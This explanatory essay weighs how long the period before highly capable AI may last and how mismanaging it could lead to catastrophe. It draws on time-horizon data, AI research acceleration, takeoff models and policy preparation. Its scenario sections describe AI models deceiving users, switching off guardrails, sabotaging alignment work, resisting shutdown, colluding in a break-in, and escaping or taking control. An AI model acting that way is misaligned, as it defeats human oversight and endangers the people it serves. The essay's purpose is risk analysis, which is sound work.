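# Risks of mismanaging the transition period before highly capable AI systems arrive

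## What is the transition period, and how long might it last?

The transition period is the interval between current AI systems and systems that surpass human experts in nearly every field. Several companies are openly trying to build such systems, but nobody has yet, and researchers disagree about how soon anyone could. Much of the work that would make these systems safe has to be done during this period, including research on how to control them, security for the data centres that run them, laws, and agreements between states.

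A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Frontier companies train and run these models on *compute*, meaning chips together with the data centres and electricity they need. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a frontier company's compute among three competing uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research includes testing models, studying what goes on inside them, and *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

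*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build even better ones. Some of this already happens, because much of AI research is programming and models now program well. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

If we count from December 2026, the length of the transition period depends on what marks its end, which is harder to define. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes one possible endpoint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls it "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks of days or weeks, and cheap enough to run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called top-expert-dominating AI, which beats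 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Either milestone would end the period. Superintelligence would come later, perhaps soon after, so a forecast of its arrival gives only a latest date for the end of the period.

The AI Futures Project also defines a *takeoff period* at the end of the transition. It runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates the coding in AI research, to top-expert-dominating AI.

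People can waste the transition period through coordination failure, haste, or weak preparation. In a coordination failure, two companies would both prefer six more months of testing, but each skips it because the other might not wait. Developing as fast as possible for this reason is called *racing*. A company can also rush development or deployment without any rival, for example by giving a new model access to its own servers before staff have finished checking how the model behaves. Preparation is too weak if, for example, a legislature takes two years to pass a rule on automated AI research and the research is automated in one. The three problems reinforce each other, since racing often causes haste, but solving one doesn't solve the others. For example, a treaty that ended all racing would not provide a working method of alignment.

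### Calendar time and usable time

A month near the end of the period may be worth much less than a month now, because more happens in it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace is a problem only because technology can accelerate while people and institutions do not. The paper therefore adds a second version, in which the century's technology arrives on its usual dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

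Gan's model of the takeoff period puts rough numbers on the same effect. An index F measures capability: it stands at 0 when the Automated Coder arrives and at 1 when top-expert-dominating AI does. Better models speed up research: for the same compute, research at the end of the period goes ten times as fast as at the start. Compute itself doubles every six months. Gan takes the whole climb to last 18 months at full speed, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate. Suppose also that quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed of research. The equations then have a simple solution, with t in months since the Automated Coder:

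1 − 10^(−F) = 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)

After nine months, halfway through the eighteen, the index stands at 0.18. After twelve it stands at 0.29. It passes 0.5 only at about month fifteen, so half of the gain comes in the last three months. I would not rely on the exact values, because the index has no natural unit and the tenfold speed-up is a judgement, but any model in which AI speeds up AI research will have this shape. A regulator who reads "eighteen months" and schedules the difficult decisions for month fifteen will have only three months left, with half of the gain still to come.

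AI advisers could recover some of this time, and Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly agrees but still expects good decisions to be limited by how fast people can think and by institutions' schedules, however good the advice is.

### How fast the models are improving

Most arguments about the length of the period start from one chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. A horizon of 27 hours means that the model has an even chance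 of completing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model runs for that long.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that the time horizons METR measures for AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, but public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

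If the trend held, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in roughly nine and a half months. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or about 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which was seven months or a little more before 2024. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the current doubling time.

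| Months per doubling | From 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) | From 27 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 4.5 | 12 months | 28 months |
| 7 | 18 months | 43 months |

At the fast rate, then, models reach a working month around September 2027, and at the slow rate around June 2028.

Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in the test, and those are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. It is also unclear which horizon would correspond to an important milestone. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years at 80 percent reliability, but in April he cut this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. At the November rate, that revision alone makes the forecast date almost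 six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon would work as a marker and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They also noted that people disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards as compute grows. If it does, the dates in the table are too late.

The measurements are also uncertain, though much of that uncertainty does not affect the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as estimates instead of known quantities. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people. An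 error of that size in the 27-hour figure would shift the nine and a half months by about four months either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis did not address.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore required little improvement in ability. But the best models had horizons above 30 minutes by March 2025, and above that point Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR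 assumes. His result casts more doubt on fitting one line to the whole history than on the recent pace of growth.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether models already speed up the development of their successors matters more for the length of the transition period than their time horizons, which describe what they can do in a test. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on this question except what companies chose to tell them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far.

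According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

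*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

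The headline ratio is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which it says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the result unsurprising, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

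Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted parts include the reasons for the 80 percent guess and the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can roughly check the claim that progress sped up, but they have to take METR's word that AI is the cause. METR has no evident motive to exaggerate, and it notes that the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations.

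If the estimate is right, the doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, better methods must now supply three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. In a simple model that weights labour and compute equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates that the present figure is perhaps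 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

This estimate depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for two thirds, the range of four to nine would shrink to roughly three to five. Even that would be a large change in how AI companies do research, and Cotra thinks it could compound, with a naive extrapolation giving superintelligence within a year.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts half of this. He thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for the full automation of AI research. But whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence depends on how far extra labour can replace extra compute. A twofold speed-up without a compute shortage rules out the most pessimistic views, which Davidson says some economists have held. It does not rule out a shortage that begins somewhat later, which he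 always found more plausible. Some methods may also be discoverable only in larger training runs, in which case a company with plenty of automated researchers would still have to wait for more chips.

In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, nearly four months of warning time had passed before the review was published on 5 November and outsiders could read about it.

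### Forecasts of the end

The AI Futures Project's 18-month estimate for the takeoff period assumes full speed and starts at the Automated Coder, so the total length of the transition depends on when that milestone arrives. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought the Automated Coder was as likely to arrive before late 2029 as after. By April, he had moved that date to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published after METR's assessment, forecasts that a more advanced milestone will probably arrive during 2027, when a company would rather keep its AI researcher than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. It also puts the speed-up METR attributes to AI five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario, which many readers had thought extreme.

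In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026), a contributor to METR's time-horizon report, goes further and puts the median for superintelligence perhaps in early 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. An 18-month takeoff ending then would start in the summer of 2026, so either takeoff has already begun or it will be shorter than the AI Futures Project estimated.

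Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions from the same weeks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a takeover by AI systems was possible within six to twelve months. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Others were sceptical. The agreement among the short forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these people were responding to one METR document about one company, and if that document is wrong, their forecasts will be too.

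Past forecasts still give some reason to take them seriously. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly: what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and possibly much further. Multiplying his one to two years by Todd's factor of one to three gives a rough range of early 2027 to early 2032, which is compatible with both Jurkovic's and Patel's views.

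One argument for a longer period is that growth in compute may slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which forecasts fast progress, estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably well within a decade. With a thousandfold gain from better algorithms, effective compute would rise about fivefold a year over the decade, compared with at least tenfold a year up to 2025. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it would improve at about 70 percent of its earlier pace. The estimate assumes that compute and algorithms keep contributing in the same proportions as before, so it would not hold if automated research brought large gains.

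AI progress may slow sooner because of limits on scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. Once it takes up a large share, they can expand it only as fast as that supply grows.

Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress on tests may not carry over fully to research. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three that lean towards programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some of that other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable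 Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which include choosing a research direction, but they started from a lower level.

Company data support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months. That would delay the short forecasts without refuting them. But Naam finds that OpenAI's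 horizons grew much more slowly between June and October, so the lag is widening. Other writers expect a long transition period because they think organisations will be slow to adopt even capable models.

The internal figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in researchers' labour, unless most of that gain comes from short tasks that people still choose, check and combine. That is possible, and it would make people the next bottleneck. For the transition period to end in 2028, models would also have to take over the choosing and checking, and there is much less public evidence for that than there is on coding.

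## How could a badly used interval end in catastrophe?

Losing time does no harm by itself, whether the transition lasts two years or six. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catastrophe needs both a mechanism powerful enough to cause one and safeguards too weak to stop it. A safeguard might be a company's decision not to release a dangerous model, or restricted permissions that keep a misaligned model from doing damage. Safeguards take time to build, and racing companies are tempted to skip them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

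### Four paths from lost time to disaster

The best-known path starts when a company builds a misaligned system before anyone can check it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why automated research makes this more likely. As AI models take over the work, staff have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. Other models are not yet reliable overseers. A misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successor, or escape and keep running on computers that its developer doesn't control. If safety staff need three months to examine a model and a new one arrives every month, a model may help build its successor before they finish examining it. A short interval makes this path much more dangerous, though extra months help only if the company uses them for checking.

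Dangerous capabilities could also reach attackers before defences exist. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects defenders to gain more in the end. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that cheap coding removes the trade-off between adding features and fixing bugs, and that even a small organisation could afford AI security staff around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons. Because open models keep improving, he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a temporary measure that allows time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and screening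 of DNA orders. The critical period is between the first closed model with a dangerous capability and the first open one. If that period comes early and governments waste it, a long transition is little help.

A company, a faction inside a government, or a state could use a short lead to seize lasting power. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They estimate that once models match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its present compute. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but AI systems might not leak, resign or refuse. A state could also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might strike first. The danger depends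 on how much capability a lead represents. A three-month lead is small at today's pace, but if research goes ten times as fast, it equals thirty months of today's progress. A long, slow start to the transition therefore offers little protection if the end is fast. Spreading capabilities more widely would reduce the danger from such leads, although it could make attacks by small groups easier.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human participation. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Suppose a firm lets an AI choose its suppliers because the AI does it better and faster. Competitors have to follow or lose business, and the same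 reasoning then applies to hiring and investment. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as one funded by oil does, and automated police and armies cannot refuse orders. In culture, harmful ideologies have always needed living human followers, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could spread one without human followers.

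Redistribution is the obvious remedy, and Barak thinks democratic governments would have to respond to widespread economic pain. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would make citizens dependent on the state at a time when it no longer needed them. At first, people might be richer than ever and lose only relative influence. Later, competition for land and energy could make necessities unaffordable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes an earlier stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well.

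*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. The scenarios are long enough to offer many chances for interruption. But they don't depend on a short interval, and a slower transition could leave more time for delegation to AI. Citizens have more bargaining power to secure lasting rights while the state still needs their work, and they could waste that opportunity.

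### *Catastrophe through Chaos*

These paths could also overlap, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). This is his median scenario if a catastrophe happens, but he thinks AI development could plausibly go very well.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, alignment works well enough to make AI extremely useful but not well enough to make superintelligence safe. Models sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off their guardrails. Some accidents cause economic damage, and a few kill people. Each time, developers weigh the harm against the benefits and keep the model in use. Hobbhahn concedes that in a strict sense they are right, because the early systems do more good than harm. Critics worry about the systems that will follow, but no single failure of the current models is alarming enough to justify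 drastic action. Scheming becomes normal, and developers excuse it by pointing out how good the models are at coding.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, at least three companies are within six months of each other, and new methods leak between them. Their leaders understand that they are racing, but none will pause alone. Governments have passed no adequate rules, and few politicians understand the technology. The military partly controls the companies, so nobody is sure who is responsible for what. AI goes from transforming the economy to superintelligence within six months to three years. War, misuse, and takeover by a company, a country, or AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Officials decide under pressure with poor information, and everybody can blame somebody else for having to continue. Eventually one of these dangers causes an irreversible disaster, though Hobbhahn does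 not claim to know which.

The dangers are worse together because the same few people have to deal with all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when officials can concentrate on it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 23 percent. If divided attention doubles each risk to 10 percent, that chance rises to 41 percent. Separate plans for each danger may therefore fail when all five arrive together.

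Hobbhahn's account is hard to test because almost any disaster would fit it, and he finds it unsatisfying. Barak has a similar view of how things would go wrong, which he calls a "hot mess", but he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

In the racing branch of *AI 2027*, the disaster follows from one decision. The fictional American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then an older model finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it often thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and return to the older model.

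A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The researchers then make their case to a joint committee of company and government representatives. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the misalignment, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. Humans lose their last plausible chance of control around December 2027, about three months after the discovery.

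OpenBrain is moving so fast that a two-month pause would give up nearly nine years' worth of algorithmic progress, which makes the committee's decision difficult. Still, two changed votes could have stopped Agent-4, whereas no committee in Hobbhahn's story has that power. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), is closer to Hobbhahn's assumptions because it has several leaders, with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 also resists being shut down in this scenario, so even a vote to stop might come too late.

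### Would a warning shot bring a response in time?

The main objection to these stories is that something alarming would happen first and people would act. A *warning shot* is an AI incident serious enough to show a larger danger but small enough to recover from. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such incidents now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, partly because models' abilities are so uneven. Governments can also move fast when frightened, as they did with stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic.

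Barak, too, expects warning signs before anything like the racing branch. He thinks current models cheat or overreach on the task they have, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore, in his view, use models to monitor one another, and monitoring throughout training should help catch scheming early if it emerges. His assumption that models won't collude has looked weaker since July 2026. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation coordinated a break-in at another company that month. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, written after that incident, still predicts a strong public reaction eventually, but says society mostly isn't waking up to the risk yet.

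An incident changes little if people misread it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Others may see a break-in by AI agents as an ordinary security failure and respond with better passwords. To support a halt, the incident would have to show that the system did something its developers never intended, that a patch would not remove the cause, and that a more capable system could do the same with much worse results. The most dangerous systems may never provide this evidence, because one that could plan a takeover would have reason to wait until it could succeed.

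The warning also has to reach people who can stop development. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning as convincing if more than half of policy-makers want to stop. That seems the wrong test, because a few people control frontier development. The leaders of the leading companies and of the American and Chinese governments would all have to be convinced, and each would need reason to think the others would stop too.

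Without such grounds, a warning could even speed up the race, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a formal model. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, that its rival's has a 20 percent chance, and that one of them will certainly deploy. By its own estimate, going first cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. If a warning shot doubles the developer's estimate of the damage, it also doubles the benefit of going first. If the two systems seem equally risky, the size of the damage makes no difference to who should deploy. The paper concludes that a warning shot helps only if it leads to measures that change the payoffs, such as liability for the damage or an obligation to share the winnings.

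Finally, the warning has to come early enough for people to investigate, agree on a response and enforce it before they lose control. If that takes six months, then in Gan's model of the takeoff period the warning must come by month twelve, when AI has made less than a third of the period's progress. A system at that level would have to frighten governments into stopping. If people lose control before the period ends, the warning must come from a still weaker system.

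A fast response can also make matters worse. In Barak's example, terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Work on frontier AI then continues in secret, for research and national security. China begins its own secret program, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike.

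Warning shots are most useful against misaligned systems and attacks by outsiders, where a visible incident can reveal the danger. They offer less protection against a group preparing to seize power, because it would try to hide its preparations, and against gradual disempowerment, which may produce no incident.

### If alignment takes longer than the interval

Some people think that even a well-managed transition of a few years would be too short. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would kill everyone, and cites proposals by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others for an immediate halt.

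*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* tries to accept nearly all of the optimists' assumptions, including that experiments on weaker models are informative, the first superintelligences are somewhat nice, and strong defences stop any one system from suddenly taking over. Its author still expects most biological humans to die out 10 to 80 years later unless somebody fully solves alignment early on. Digital minds are easy to copy, and some lineages will put more effort than others into acquiring resources. A lineage that starts with 1 percent of the resources and grows 10 percent faster per generation than the rest has more than half after 50 generations. Those generations could pass quickly for minds that run hundreds or thousands of times as fast as ours. The author is only moderately confident in this view and accepts that well-meaning AI systems could prevent the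 outcome if they coordinated soon enough.

Much depends on whether misalignment grows or shrinks as models build their successors. If it shrinks by 20 percent with each generation, about a tenth remains after ten generations, but if it grows by 20 percent, there is about six times as much. Barak thinks developers can make it shrink through investment and careful execution, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen. If he is wrong, a few well-used years would not be enough to finish the research, but they could be enough to discover that misalignment was growing and to develop ways of verifying a halt before one became necessary.

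## What needs to be ready, and can AI systems do the work?

A well-used transition period would produce at least five things: tested alignment methods, ways to oversee models, security for the models, defences against cyber and biological attack, and agreements on who holds power afterwards. All five take years at the usual pace, and AI can speed up some much more than others.

### What finished work would look like

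Finished alignment work would include a *safety case* for each new model, which is a structured argument, open to outside review, that the system is safe enough for a given use. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for a system that surpasses human experts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, where misalignment does little harm and is often easy to catch. The methods may stop working on stronger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) notes that some failures may also appear only after a model has worked alone for days. Each test of a fix for such a failure would then take days too, and researchers would have to repeat it many times.

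Oversight has to work even where alignment has failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. Developers usually have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. Models are becoming harder to oversee, according to the Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A monitor that works on this year's models may miss what next year's do, so this work is never finished. A reasonable standard would be that no model goes into use until its monitor has caught deliberate sabotage by an equally capable model.

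A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Protecting them is slow because it involves buildings, chips and staff as well as software, and because every restriction on access hinders the researchers who use them. A company could consider its weights secure if neither the model itself nor a foreign intelligence service with an employee's help could get them out. Until then, a thief could catch up with the developer in a day, and later fixes would not reach the stolen copy.

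Defences against biological attack are slow to build because much of the work is physical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and a system for detecting and tracking new pathogens. AI could help design all of these, but factories still have to make the lamps and electricians have to install them. The defences would be ready when hospitals, power stations and food suppliers could keep running through an outbreak of a new disease. In cyber defence, AI now finds flaws quickly, but people still have to check each one, fix it, and get users to install the fix.

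Agreements about power include treaties between states, limits on what a government or company may do with AI, and rules for the AI systems themselves. For example, if a developer tells a model to obey both the US Constitution and the President, someone has to decide what the model should do if the two conflict, and how sure it must be before it refuses an order. Negotiators could spend years on questions like these. A finished agreement would include answers that the parties had accepted in advance and a way for each party to check that the others' models followed them.

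### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people will need to prepare quickly for much more than misaligned AI. They think AI that can replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI labour was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote, because the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. This growth adds little to total research while AI does only a tiny share of it. But once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI labour.

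Making a century of research progress in a decade takes much more than ten times the effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, which is roughly a doubling every year. A simple sum gives a similar answer. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, a century of it adds up to (1.04^100 − 1) / 0.04, or about 1,240 times this year's effort, which is close to the total from ten years of annual doubling, 2^10 − 1, or 1,023 times.

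MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily exceeds this requirement. It assumes that training runs stop growing when AI reaches human level, and that advances in AI do not speed up further AI research. Better algorithms still let the same compute do 2.5 times as much work each year, and the compute for running models doubles, so AI labour grows fivefold each year and ten-million-fold over the decade. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, AI labour grows a thousand times more than it needs to.

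The allowance for experiments is the weakest step because it is a judgement. If an experiment takes five years, extra thinking won't shorten it to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulated biology could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine didn't advance. That may save the forecast, but it makes preparation harder, because drug trials and treaties are among the things that would speed up least, while cyberattacks would be among the first to speed up.

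MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments whose handling would greatly affect how good the future is. AI takeover is one of them. Another is drone warfare, because one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. States could race to claim resources in space, and a temporary lead there could become permanent. If digital minds deserve political rights, a rule of one vote per copy would let whichever mind copied itself fastest win elections. Some challenges are opportunities, such as using AI to find agreements that human negotiators would miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to have left many out, since nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the following century's problems. That favours general preparation, such as better forecasting and advice for decision-makers, over detailed plans for each challenge.

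### What cannot wait for better AI

One could argue that alignment is the only preparation that matters, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one could deal with the other challenges better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They see little point in expanding the manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later.

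Some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. More capable AI would not help afterwards, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already hold a lot of power than to take over on its own.

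Other problems can be solved by agreement only for a limited time. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose one of them has a 20 percent chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20 percent share gives it the same amount on average without the risk of ending up with nothing. If each country values a share at its square root, the guarantee is worth 0.45 to this country and the gamble 0.20, while its rival gets 0.89 from the agreement instead of 0.80. Once one side has won, it no longer faces the risk that gave it this reason to share.

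MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making the winner keep its promise would be very challenging, and suggest that AI systems could enforce the deal. But both countries would have to trust those systems, which depends on alignment and oversight work that is also unfinished. Signing an agreement early is still useful if it gives each side time to build ways of checking on the other.

Some delays would remain no matter how good AI became. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so in an 18-month takeoff, whoever was in charge at the start would probably still be in charge at the end. Voters and company boards who want more responsible people in those positions have to choose them before the takeoff begins. Officials also need time to learn enough about AI to judge the advice it gives them, and in 2025 many who worked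 on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models.

### Handing the work to AI agents

A leading plan for finishing alignment in time is to let AI do a growing share of the research. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. They then confirm that these agents are not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Each generation of agents helps to align the next, and people hand over primary responsibility once agents are better than them at all the relevant tasks. The plan relies on each new generation being only slightly more capable than the one that aligns it.

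The strongest reason to try this is that AI labour is cheap. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on each research agent and paid human researchers $150 an hour. For the price of one researcher's 40-hour week, a laboratory could run 37 agents during the same hours, or about nine around the clock all week.

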